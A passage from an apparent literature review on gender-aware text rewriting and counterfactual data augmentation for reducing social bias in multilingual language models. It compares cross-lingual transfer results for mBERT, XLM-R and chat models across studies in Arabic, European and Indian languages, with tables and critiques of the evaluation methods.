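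Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020), in *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, trained one model for both directions and gave it information about each word's grammar. It scored 74.4 out of 100 on the same test, compared with 70.8 for the earlier system. This score, F0.5, combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. The researchers found that 68% of the remaining errors were words the model should have changed but didn't.

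The words in a sentence can depend on the genders of both the speaker and the listener. In the Arabic for "I am glad to know you", the word for "glad" depends on the speaker's gender, and the ending for a plural "you" depends on the listeners'. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) describes a system that can produce all four combinations of speaker and listener gender. It identifies the words that mark each person's gender, generates possible replacements with a lookup table, a grammar tool and a neural model, and uses a language model to choose the best sentence. With 80,326 annotated sentences available, the system scored 88.4 on a new test set.

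The system still made more mistakes when the target was feminine. With a male speaker, it made errors in 268 sentences when the listener was male and 480 when the listener was female. When the researchers used it to correct Google Translate's output, translations for women improved most. The BLEU score rose from 11.0 to 13.2 for a woman speaking to a woman, but only from 13.6 to 13.7 for a man speaking to a man. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) presents a tool that applies the system and highlights the gendered words for the user.

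Alhafni and colleagues acknowledge that offering only masculine and feminine forms excludes non-binary people. They knew of no published sociolinguistic research on alternatives in Arabic.

### Neutral and inclusive forms

Other rewriters aim for text that mentions every gender or none. In many gendered languages, the masculine plural can refer to a mixed group, so a text about "engineers" in general looks like a text about men. These rewriters remove this ambiguity instead of producing a female version of the text.

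Gender-neutral rewriting is easier in English because "they" can replace "he" or "she". *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) presents an English system for this and notes that few other languages have settled on neutral pronouns and word endings. Results for German show that the task can be much harder.

Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, trained a rewriter for German, where "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder. A set of rules would have to tell people from objects before changing anything. They avoided this by working backwards:

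1. They collected German web sentences that already used gender-fair forms, which name all genders.
2. They translated the sentences into English and back into German with ordinary translation programs. About 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine.
3. They trained a model to turn the masculine versions back into the originals.

The translation programs' bias thus supplied 8.8 million training examples without handwritten rules for German grammar. In gendered test sentences, 20.6% of the words differed from a human gender-fair version before rewriting and 13.2% afterwards. With a system that used many handwritten rules, 15.0% still differed. With the same researchers' English rewriter, less than 0.5% did.

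Readers still noticed an improvement. The researchers recruited 294 volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination and asked them to rate how gender-fair paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.8, the program's versions 2.9 and the human versions 4.0. About two thirds of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free text without gender-fair wording is better than a gender-fair text with errors. German speakers in general might be less tolerant of the errors.

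*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) avoids new spellings in French by replacing masculine plurals with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on the people in the group. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes "le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). The article, adjective and verb must also change from plural to singular.

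The researchers' rule-based system, which uses a dictionary of 315 collective nouns, reduced the share of words that differed from human rewrites from 12.5% to 3.8%. With Claude 3 Opus, a large language model from 2024, the share was 12.3% when the model had to find the collective nouns itself and 4.5% when the researchers supplied them from the dictionary. Without the dictionary, the model turned a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to "le négoce", or trade. Current models might need less help, but even a correct collective noun can change the meaning. For example, replacing "soldiers" with "the army" can turn a claim about some soldiers into one about the whole army.

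*GFG* (2024) proposes tests of whether language models can find gendered expressions in Italian and replace them with fair ones, including new forms such as "lə professorə", which ends in a neutral vowel instead of the masculine or feminine ending. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) found that model size mattered more than extra training on Italian for gender-neutral rewriting. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) reports that GPT could produce neutral Italian translations after seeing a few examples, but that judgements of acceptability were partly subjective.

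Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, consider fully neutral Polish largely unnatural, so they aim for text that names women explicitly. They finetuned several language models on human rewrites, including 23,532 proofreading examples. Before finetuning, the Polish model Bielik-11B had an F1 score of 0.4 out of 100 for making the right changes. Showing it a few examples in the prompt raised the score to 1.8, and finetuning raised it to 59.9. The finetuned model still missed 44% of the necessary changes.

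### Fairer models or corrected output?

A rewriter can change a model's training text or correct its output. Correcting the output can give a female doctor the right word for her job, but the model will still associate doctors with men. Training on rewritten text might weaken that association, but it can't supply the gender of a user who hasn't mentioned it.

| Work | Languages | What the researchers did with the rewrites |
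|---|---|---|
| Zmigrod and colleagues | Spanish, Hebrew, French, Italian | Trained language models on them and measured stereotyping |
| Habash and colleagues | Arabic | Corrected translations |
| Alhafni and colleagues | Arabic | Corrected translations, and trained the rewriter itself on extra examples |
| Amrhein and colleagues | German | Corrected existing text |
| Doyen and Todirascu | French | Corrected existing text, and suggested using the rewrites as training data |
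| Wróblewska and Żuk | Polish | Trained language models to proofread and translate inclusively |

The Polish project does change the models, but a model that can rewrite a text inclusively on request may still associate engineers with men. Zmigrod and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who tested whether training on rewritten text weakens such associations.

A developer could use one of the other rewriters for CDA, as Habash and colleagues suggest for theirs. But the Arabic systems change only words that refer to the speaker or the listener, while encyclopedias and news mostly describe people in the third person. These systems also leave names unchanged, which would keep the link between male names and male-dominated jobs that Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried to break in English. The German and French rewriters would teach a model to use inclusive or collective nouns, which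 is a different goal from making "ingeniera" as likely as "ingeniero". A developer without a suitable rewriter could instead translate English counterfactuals, provided the translation program doesn't change references to women back to masculine forms.

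## Does training on perturbed English text reduce bias in other languages?

Training on perturbed English text has lowered bias scores in other languages in some experiments and raised them in others. The results depend heavily on the model and the test. No experiment has fully separated the effect of the perturbation from the effect of extra training in English. When researchers finetuned multilingual chat models on PANDA, bias scores fell more consistently, but the models became worse at answering questions and at replying in the user's language.

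### Why transfer is plausible

A multilingual model is a single model trained on text in many languages. For example, mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, learned from a larger collection of text in 100 languages. These models use the same parameters for every language, so training on English text also changes how they process German or Thai.

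Multilingual models also tend to compute similar vectors for words with similar meanings in different languages. If the vectors for "engineer" and the German "Ingenieur" are close together, training on swapped English sentences that weakens the link between "engineer" and "he" may also weaken the link between "Ingenieur" and "er". This effect, in which training in one language changes how a model handles another, is called cross-lingual transfer. If it worked reliably, a developer could debias a model once, using English word lists and the PANDA dataset, without needing new word lists and datasets for each language.

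But the overlap between languages is only partial. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) plotted the vectors that the multilingual chat model Aya Expanse computed for 100 sentences in English, French, German and Dutch. The sentences formed a separate cluster for each language. If the vectors reflected only meaning, each sentence would appear next to its translations. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but this one suggests that the vectors carry a lot of information about the language.

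*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) cites earlier research that found that some directions in a multilingual model's vector space carry information shared by all languages, while others carry information specific to one. Debiasing in English should therefore transfer to other languages if it changes the shared information, but it may help them little if it mainly changes how the model handles English words.

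### Adapters trained on English counterfactuals

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, tested transfer with a method called ADELE. They inserted adapters, the small networks that Xie and Lukasiewicz later used with BERT and GPT-2, into the 12 layers of mBERT and froze everything else. Each adapter computes

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

Here h is the layer's output, a vector of 768 numbers. D compresses it to 48 numbers, g is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 768 numbers. The adapter then adds this result to r, the layer's output before a final rescaling step. Across the 12 layers, the D and U matrices have 12 × 2 × 768 × 48 = 884,736 parameters in total, less than 1% of the number in the English BERT.

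The researchers trained the adapters on a third of English Wikipedia and a collection of books, together with copies in which a program had swapped 193 pairs of gender words. The combined text had about 105 million sentences, all in English.

They then tested the model in English and German with BEC-Pro, a set of 2,700 sentence pairs that link a male or female word to a profession. The test measures how much more likely a gender word becomes when the model can see the profession:

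association = log (probability with the profession visible ÷ probability with the profession hidden)

The bias score is the male word's association minus the female word's. Suppose that revealing the word "mechanic" raises the male word's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the female word's from 0.2 to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the associations are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so the bias is 1.10. Revealing the profession has tripled the ratio of the male word's probability to the female word's.

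After treatment, the average score fell by 63% in English, from 0.81 to 0.30, and by 39% in German, from 1.10 (a tripling) to 0.67 (a doubling). More than half of the effect therefore carried over to German, even though the adapters' training text contained no German.

A second test, which covered more languages, used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure whether words for men are closer to science words and words for women are closer to art words. A negative effect size means the associations are the reverse of this stereotype.

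| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 0.20 |
| German | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Spanish | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Italian | 1.02 | −0.25 |
| Croatian | −0.57 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Turkish | −0.55 | −0.33 |

Of the six target languages, only Italian and Russian had a statistically significant bias to begin with. The adapters removed it in Italian but barely reduced it in Russian. The Croatian score changed sign, but neither value is significant. Lauscher and colleagues also calculated the scores without the model's first layer of word vectors. In those results, the Spanish and Italian figures are identical, as are the German and Russian ones, so some figures may be copying errors.

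The German result on BEC-Pro is therefore the study's best evidence of transfer, but the researchers did not train control adapters on the same English text without the swaps.

The effect of debiasing may also weaken when a developer adapts the model to a task. Lauscher and colleagues finetuned the English BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs such as "woman bought a car" and "physician bought a car". The correct answer is that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. After 25,000 finetuning examples, much of the adapters' benefit had disappeared.

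The researchers reduced this loss by freezing the debiasing adapters and training a second set of adapters for the task. The share of correct answers on the gender test rose from 12.7% to 55.7%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. They did not repeat this experiment in other languages.

### Overcorrection and small samples

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reported that counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) made mBERT's bias 0.16% worse. On the same measure, SentenceDebias, which subtracts a "bias direction" from the model's vectors, reduced bias by 13%, and dropout reduced it by 10%. These figures are averages over English, French, German and Dutch, with each language used for both debiasing and testing.

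English CDA did worse than the average for all four languages. The researchers trained mBERT further on a tenth of English Wikipedia with group words swapped, then tested it on translated CrowS-Pairs sentences. The first three result columns show how often the model preferred the stereotype before and after training, where 50 is ideal. The last column shows the average distance from 50, so lower is better.

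| Test language | Gender | Race | Religion | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 → 50.8 | 44.2 → 39.7 | 60.0 → 75.3 | 6.1 → 13.4 |
| French | 50.8 → 59.7 | 59.2 → 56.4 | 71.7 → 71.7 | 11.1 → 12.6 |
| German | 60.9 → 53.3 | 57.1 → 51.5 | 59.2 → 66.4 | 9.3 → 10.8 |
| Dutch | 56.3 → 56.6 | 65.8 → 66.4 | 80.8 → 76.9 | 17.7 → 16.8 |

The average distance increased in English, French and German and fell slightly in Dutch. Reusens and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to overcorrection, where debiasing pushes a model past balance. If a method lowers every score by 8 points, a model that starts at 60 improves to 52, but one that starts at 52 falls to 44, three times as far from the ideal of 50 as before. This happens more easily the less biased a model is at the start. In one clear case, applying another method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in English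 lowered the model's gender score in French from 50.8 to 45.6.

Overcorrection can explain only a small part of the increase in English. The race score, which was already below 50, fell further, but most of the increase comes from religion, where the model became much more likely to prefer the stereotype. Xie and Lukasiewicz also found that CDA raised the English BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion, so the cause may be the word lists or the test rather than the use of a multilingual model.

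The German figures seem to contradict each other. The average distance from 50 increased, even though the gender and race scores moved closer to 50 by more in total than the religion score moved away. This can happen if the researchers measured each small sample's distance from 50 before averaging. For example, scores of 65 and 41 average 53, which is 3 points from the ideal, but their average distance from 50 is 12 points. Reusens and colleagues mention overcorrection of gender bias in German, which suggests that some samples fell below 50 while others stayed above it.

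Each sample had only 40 sentence pairs per axis. With samples that small, a model that chose at random, with no preference for stereotypes, would still score about 6.3 points away from 50 on average. The untreated mBERT's average distance in English was 6.1, so there was little measurable bias to remove. The researchers used three samples and three training runs, which makes the averages more stable but doesn't reduce the distance expected by chance.

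### A different model, a different score

Zhou and Lu got better results with XLM-R. They also trained on a tenth of English Wikipedia, but they used a larger test of 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items on gender, race, nationality and religion, which they translated into Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian with Google Translate. The table shows how much each method reduced the bias score when they applied it only in English.

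| Test language | CDA | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

CDA reduced the score in every language, but by less than half as much outside English. The remaining bias was large. In Thai, for example, a 3.9% reduction would lower the score from 63.4 to about 61, while the English score was 37.1 before any treatment.

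Dropout worked about as well as CDA in Thai and Indonesian, although it doesn't swap any words. Both methods involve further training on English Wikipedia, which may account for part of the reduction in bias. Like Lauscher and colleagues' study, this one had no comparison model trained on the same text without either treatment.

The bias score also measures something different from the usual CrowS-Pairs percentage. For each sentence s, Zhou and Lu add up the log probabilities of the words that the two versions share, which gives a total PS(s). If s̄ is the version about the other group, their normalised bias score is

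NBS = average of |PS(s) − PS(s̄)| ÷ W

where W is the average size of the totals in all five languages. Dividing by W makes it possible to compare models whose probabilities are on different scales.

Suppose a test has two pairs. The stereotype gets a total of −20 and its alternative −25 in the first pair, and these totals are swapped in the second. The model scores the stereotype higher in one of the two pairs, so its CrowS-Pairs score is 50, the best possible. But the totals differ by 5 in each pair and their average size is 22.5, so its NBS is 0.22, or 22 if multiplied by 100, as the published scores seem to be. A model that scored the stereotype higher by 5 in both pairs would have the same NBS of 22 but a CrowS-Pairs score of 100, the worst possible.

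NBS therefore measures how much a change of group affects the probabilities, regardless of direction, so it can't show whether a model prefers stereotypes or whether debiasing has overcorrected. It can also fall because a model has become worse at the language. Zhou and Lu point out this problem for Qwen 2.5, which scored low in Thai apparently because it hardly understands Thai. They did not check how well XLM-R handled each language after debiasing.

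In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) translated CrowS-Pairs into German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. They tested mBERT and XLM-R, comparing their multilingual method with ordinary CDA in one language. They don't name that language, but it appears to be English. The table shows how far the gender scores are from 50.

| Model | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
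|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, untreated | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| mBERT, CDA | 12.7 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| XLM-R, untreated | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| XLM-R, CDA | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 3.2 |

CDA doubled mBERT's average distance and halved XLM-R's. Together with the earlier studies, this suggests that CDA in English works better with XLM-R than with mBERT. The pattern held for religion, where CDA improved XLM-R's average from 15.6 to 10.4 and worsened mBERT's from 16.1 to 19.3, but not for race, where CDA made both models worse.

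The gender result for XLM-R also did not hold on another test, Multilingual Bias Evaluation, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to male and female words in pairs of similar sentences. By that measure, XLM-R was already fairly balanced, and CDA did poorly in Spanish and Japanese.

Liang and colleagues trained each model only once. The Chinese scores in the table are all multiples of 0.83 before rounding, which suggests that the test had 120 sentence pairs. In a test of that size, an unbiased model would score about 3.6 points away from 50 on average by chance alone. Most individual changes are therefore hard to interpret. The exception is mBERT in Spanish, where its score's distance from 50 grew by more than 18 points.

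### Finetuning chat models on PANDA

mBERT and XLM-R are masked models. The experiments in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* cover generative models instead. The researchers finetuned four instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, on about 95,000 sentences from PANDA, the English dataset of human demographic rewrites. The models were Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters. As in Görge and colleagues' experiments, the original parameters stayed frozen and only small added matrices changed.

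They used three tests that other researchers had translated from English: CrowS-Pairs in eight other languages, StereoSet in five, and the question-answering test BBQ in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. The revised version of CrowS-Pairs they used corrects some of the faults Blodgett and colleagues found. Bias fell on all three tests in nearly all cases. This is the most consistent evidence of transfer, and the BBQ results show that the effect extends to behaviour in a task.

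Finetuning on PANDA also made the models much worse at answering exam-style questions in other languages, and their text became more repetitive. They also switched languages more often. The researchers measured this by having the models continue 1,000 ordinary sentences in each language and checking whether each continuation was entirely in the same language. Before finetuning, 72% to 83% of continuations in languages other than English were, depending on the model. Finetuning lowered this share sharply. In English, the models still answered in the right language, but their answers also got worse and their text more repetitive.

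Most of the reduction in Llama 3.1's bias came during the first 20% to 30% of the training, when the model also became much worse at staying in the right language. Much less PANDA text might therefore have been enough to reduce the bias, but stopping early would not have prevented the language problem.

#### Did the perturbation cause the reduction?

The study does not directly test whether perturbing the text reduces bias, because the researchers did not finetune a model on PANDA's original, unperturbed sentences. That comparison matters because Görge and colleagues found in English that finetuning on unaltered text lowered most bias scores at least as much as finetuning on their carefully swapped text.

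Finetuning on English text is not always enough to lower bias scores. The English dataset BiasDPO has about 1,100 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a biased one, and finetuning models only on the preferred answers did not effectively reduce bias. This is only a partial control, because BiasDPO has about 1% as many examples as PANDA and contains answers to questions rather than passages from books and Wikipedia. The result therefore doesn't show whether finetuning on PANDA's original sentences would reduce bias.

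The results for different types of bias are also ambiguous. PANDA covers gender, race and age. On the English version of BBQ, finetuning Llama 3.1 on PANDA reduced bias only for gender and age, as one would expect if the perturbations caused the reduction. (The translated test doesn't cover race.) In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, it also reduced most other types of bias, such as those about disability or physical appearance. The researchers interpret this as the benefit spreading. The finetuning could also have disrupted the model's use of these languages in a way that weakened all associations.

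The test gives some protection against that second explanation. Each question also has a version with common first names in place of the groups, and the bias score leaves out questions the model can't answer in that version. A model therefore can't get a better score simply by failing to understand the questions.

Llama 3.1's results on StereoSet were more mixed. Gender bias fell in all six languages, including English. Racial bias fell in English, Korean and Turkish, and fell somewhat in Spanish, but did not fall in French or German.

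#### Does the amount of text in a language matter?

The researchers also looked for features of a language that predict how well debiasing transfers to it. They considered its family, geography and grammar, how many word pieces it shares with English, and how similarly the model represents the two languages. They also considered its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as a proxy for its share of the models' unpublished pretraining data.

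The link between a language's share of Common Crawl and the effect of training was clearest for toxicity, which was targeted with a separate dataset. In four of six models, including two that had not been instruction-tuned, toxicity fell significantly more in languages with a larger share. For bias, the link was significant in only one model, and in the two Gemma models the correlation was negative, with less debiasing in languages that had more data. The bias test covered fewer languages, so it was less likely to detect a real link, but developers can't use these results to predict from the amount of text in a language whether debiasing will work there.

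#### Preference tuning

BiasDPO is mainly used for direct preference optimisation, which trains on both the preferred and the biased answers. Only in the two Aya models did this reduce bias on all the tests, and there it did so nearly as much as PANDA. Direct preference optimisation worked better in English than in other languages. Its side effects also differed, as the Aya models' text became less fluent but more varied.

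PANDA's advantage may come partly from its size. The toxicity dataset, which like BiasDPO uses preferred and rejected answers, has 25,000 prompts. Training on it reduced toxicity in all four models. The researchers suggest that a larger version of BiasDPO might reduce bias similarly well.

The two datasets also teach different things. PANDA changes only who a sentence is about. One BiasDPO prompt asks what the model thinks of gender sensitivity training in workplaces. The preferred answer is that the training is essential, and the rejected one is that it could be unnecessary or patronising. Examples like this teach the model which opinion to express but don't test whether it treats women and men alike.

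### Why projection may transfer better

In the two studies that compared the methods directly, SentenceDebias transferred better to other languages than CDA. Reusens and colleagues debiased models in English and measured the average distance from 50 across four test languages. It was 11.1 without debiasing, 13.4 with CDA and 9.9 with SentenceDebias. In Zhou and Lu's experiments, SentenceDebias reduced the bias score outside English by 23% to 38%, compared with 4% to 6% for CDA.

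SentenceDebias is a projection method. It uses swapped sentences too, but only to find the direction in which vectors move when the group word changes. If v is that direction, with a length of 1, and h is any vector the model computes, the method replaces h with

ĥ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then ⟨h, v⟩ is 3 and the result is (0, 4).

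The model carries out this subtraction for every sentence in every language. If it represents gender along the same direction in English and Thai, the subtraction removes that direction from both. CDA is not guaranteed to affect both languages, because training adjusts the parameters to predict English words, and many of the adjustments may affect only English. Continued training on English can also make a model worse at other languages, while projection leaves the parameters unchanged.

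Zhou and Lu suggest that languages share such a direction. But the benefit would shrink quickly if the directions only roughly agreed. If the German gender direction were 30 degrees from the English one, subtracting the English direction would leave half of the German one (sin 30° = 0.5). At 60 degrees, 87% would remain.

Imperfect agreement could explain why projection transferred poorly in Aya Expanse. Peng and colleagues tried to correct this by first converting the model's vectors into a space where the languages match. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on about 153,000 sentences from TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch. One shared encoder compresses the vector for a sentence to 128 numbers, and a separate decoder for each language expands it again. For a sentence x and its translation y, training minimises the sum of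 four errors:

loss = L(x) + L(y) + L(x, y) + L(y, x)

The first two terms measure how badly the network reconstructs each sentence from itself, and the last two measure how badly it reconstructs each sentence from its translation. The encoder can make the last two small only by keeping what the translations have in common. Peng and colleagues then removed the bias direction in the compressed space and converted the vectors back.

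They applied SentenceDebias and INLP in English and tested on the same small CrowS-Pairs samples that Reusens and colleagues used. The table shows the scores' average distance from 50.

| Test language | Untreated | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
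| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

In the original space, SentenceDebias reduced bias in English but hardly changed it in the other languages. In the shared space, both methods reduced bias in all four languages, by up to 64%.

Several of the improved scores are close to 6.3, the average distance for random choices in samples of 40. An unbiased model would get such a score, but so would one whose vectors had lost the information needed to tell the sentences apart. Compressing a vector to 128 numbers discards a lot of detail, and the researchers did not report results for vectors passed through the autoencoder without debiasing. Performance on three language tasks in English changed by 0.2% to 1.3%, which makes severe damage in English unlikely. The researchers reported no such check for French, German or Dutch.

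Gonen and Goldberg objected that earlier debiasing of word vectors mostly hid the bias. That objection may also apply here, and CrowS-Pairs would not reveal gender information that remained elsewhere in the vectors.

Peng and colleagues did not test CDA, so it is unclear whether training on perturbed English text would transfer better in a model whose languages were more closely aligned. Their method also needs many translated sentences for each language, and these are scarce for languages with little text online.

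## Is it better to perturb text in the target language?

Counterfactuals in the target language have reduced bias more than English ones in some experiments, but not for every model or axis. The best evidence comes from six Indian languages, where English counterfactuals alone lowered XLM-R's average bias score from 0.89 to 0.85, and adding translated ones lowered it to 0.78. It is less certain that the swapped words cause such improvements. Two studies also trained models on unswapped text in the target language, and swapping helped in Bengali but not in Dutch.

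### Three ways to get counterfactuals

A developer who needs counterfactuals in another language has three main options:

1. Swap group words in English sentences and translate the results.
2. Make a word list in the target language, often by translating an English one, and swap words in text that speakers of the language wrote.
3. Ask a large language model to write the counterfactuals.

Swapping words in English and then translating the sentences can avoid the agreement errors that come from swapping words directly in the target language, because the translation program chooses the articles and adjectives. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) used this method because swapping several people's genders directly in an inflected language was too difficult. It also translated the same English sentences unswapped. Comparing the two shows how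 much of an effect comes from the swap and how much from training on translated text.

However, the difference between two English sentences can disappear in translation. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women, so accurate translations of "The doctor went to his home" and "The doctor went to her home" would be identical, and the pair would not help balance the text. Where the target language does mark gender, the translation program may default to the masculine form, as Google Translate often did in Arabic.

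A translated sentence may also be irrelevant to local stereotypes. For *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi, researchers translated 100 sentences from each of two gender bias datasets. One researcher judged that only 24% of the sentences from one dataset and 33% from the other were still biased in Hindi and usable in an Indian context. Counterfactuals don't need to contain stereotypes, but they can do little about local associations if the text never mentions the relevant jobs, customs or names.

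### Translated counterfactuals in six Indian languages

Vashishtha and colleagues compared English counterfactuals with translated ones in Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. They selected 20,000 sentences from English Wikipedia that contained keywords about Indian food, places, languages or religions. To swap the gender words, they used the 193 pairs from Lauscher and colleagues' study and added pairs of Indian first names. They then translated the results into all six languages.

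To measure bias, they extended DisCo, the fill-in-the-blank test, to the same languages. They translated its 14 English templates by machine, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some templates needed two versions, such as "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}" in Hindi, where the verb form is different for a man and a woman. The researchers filled the templates with first names, because names indicate gender even in languages where pronouns don't. They had 164 pairs of names for Hindi but only 19 for Tamil.

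They tested XLM-R, mBERT and IndicBERT, a small model trained on Indian languages. The table shows the average bias score over the six languages, from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully biased).

| Counterfactuals used in training | XLM-R | IndicBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The tested language | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
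| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All six and English | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In XLM-R, training on English counterfactuals alone worked as well as training on counterfactuals in the tested language alone. But the English run had 50,000 steps of 32 sentences each, or 1.6 million sentences, while the other runs made a single pass through much smaller datasets. A small amount of text in the tested language therefore achieved as much as a large amount of English text.

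The effects were weaker in mBERT. English counterfactuals made its average score slightly worse, and the best combination lowered it by only 0.03. This fits the other evidence that English CDA works better with XLM-R than with mBERT.

Vashishtha and colleagues did not train a model on the translated sentences without the swaps, so some of the improvement could come from additional training on sentences about India, whichever gender they mention. The remaining bias was also large, since even XLM-R's best average, 0.77, is much closer to fully biased than to unbiased.

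They also tried Self-Debias, which Meade and colleagues had found to be the strongest technique in English. It increased the average score in all three models, whether the prompt was in English or in the tested language. In IndicBERT, for example, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.90 with the English prompt and to 0.89 with translated prompts. So a method's success in English is a poor guide to whether it will work in a multilingual model.

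### Do related languages help one another?

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that languages from similar cultures can help one another. Training on all six Indian languages gave the lowest average in XLM-R and IndicBERT. The individual results for XLM-R are less clear:

| Tested language | Untreated | That language | That language and English | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
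| Punjabi | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Bengali | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gujarati | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Marathi | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Punjabi is the only reason that training on all six languages did better on average than pairing one with English. Without Punjabi, the pairs would do better, averaging 0.78 against 0.81 for all six. The IndicBERT results are more convincing, since training on all six did better than the pair with English in every language. The difference was largest in Gujarati, at 0.66 for all six and 0.86 for the pair.

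Using six languages also means using six times as much text. The extra text adds no new content, because all six sets are translations of the same English sentences, but it gives the model more training. A fair comparison would train a model on one language for six times as long.

Neither the amount of text nor similar grammar and vocabulary can be the whole explanation, though. Adding English to the six Indian languages increased the amount of text but made the average score worse in all three models. Tamil belongs to a different language family from the other five, yet in XLM-R it gained about as much as Hindi from the other languages' data.

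*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) gives some support for using related languages, although it introduces a projection method like SentenceDebias and does not perturb text. In tests covering eight languages, the method worked without data in the target language when data in similar languages was available. For a language with very little text, counterfactuals in a closely related language may therefore be worth trying, but a developer should still include whatever data is available in the language itself.

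### Translated word lists and native text

Liang and colleagues translated the word lists instead of the sentences. They started with Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, about 27 million tokens per language. This text keeps each language's cultural context, which a translation from English might lack. They used DeepL to translate an English list of words for gender, race and religion, and checked the Chinese and German versions by hand. They then swapped pairs such as "African" and "European" throughout the text.

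The procedure as described has no step for correcting the words around a swapped word, so in Spanish and German it can produce the kind of agreement errors that Zmigrod and colleagues designed their program to repair.

The full method, Multiple-Debias, combines these multilingual counterfactuals with Self-Debias prompts in each language. The researchers report that it reduces bias more effectively than methods using one language. We have to look at the counterfactuals separately to see what they contribute. The table shows how far the CrowS-Pairs scores are from the ideal of 50, averaged over German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. The last column is for training the whole model.

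| Model and axis | Untreated | CDA, one language | CDA, five languages | Multilingual Self-Debias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, gender | 4.71 | 9.97 | 4.85 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| mBERT, race | 7.02 | 9.04 | 7.16 | 6.39 | 5.32 |
| mBERT, religion | 16.08 | 19.26 | 15.05 | 10.80 | 14.18 |
| XLM-R, gender | 6.96 | 3.20 | 4.73 | 4.59 | 2.49 |
| XLM-R, race | 7.84 | 10.76 | 12.31 | 8.02 | 12.43 |
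| XLM-R, religion | 15.64 | 10.42 | 11.50 | 13.34 | 5.19 |

In mBERT, counterfactuals in five languages did better than counterfactuals in one, but mainly because they did less harm. With five languages, the gender and race scores stayed about the same as without treatment, and the religion score improved by a point. In XLM-R, counterfactuals in one language did better on all three scores.

Much of the combined method's success in mBERT comes from the prompts. For gender, Self-Debias alone scored 2.64 and the combination 2.66, so the counterfactuals added nothing. For religion, Self-Debias alone did better than the combination. In XLM-R, the combination did better than either method alone for gender and religion, but for race it did much worse than no treatment.

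XLM-R's race score rose from 7.84 to 12.31 with multilingual counterfactuals because of Chinese, where the distance from 50 increased from 0 to 15.2, and Japanese, where it increased from 3.3 to 15.6. The distance fell in German and Spanish. An average over several languages can therefore hide that a treatment reduces bias in some of them and increases it in others.

The evidence is also weak. Liang and colleagues trained each model only once and used small tests, which they translated with DeepL. They don't report having native speakers check the translations.

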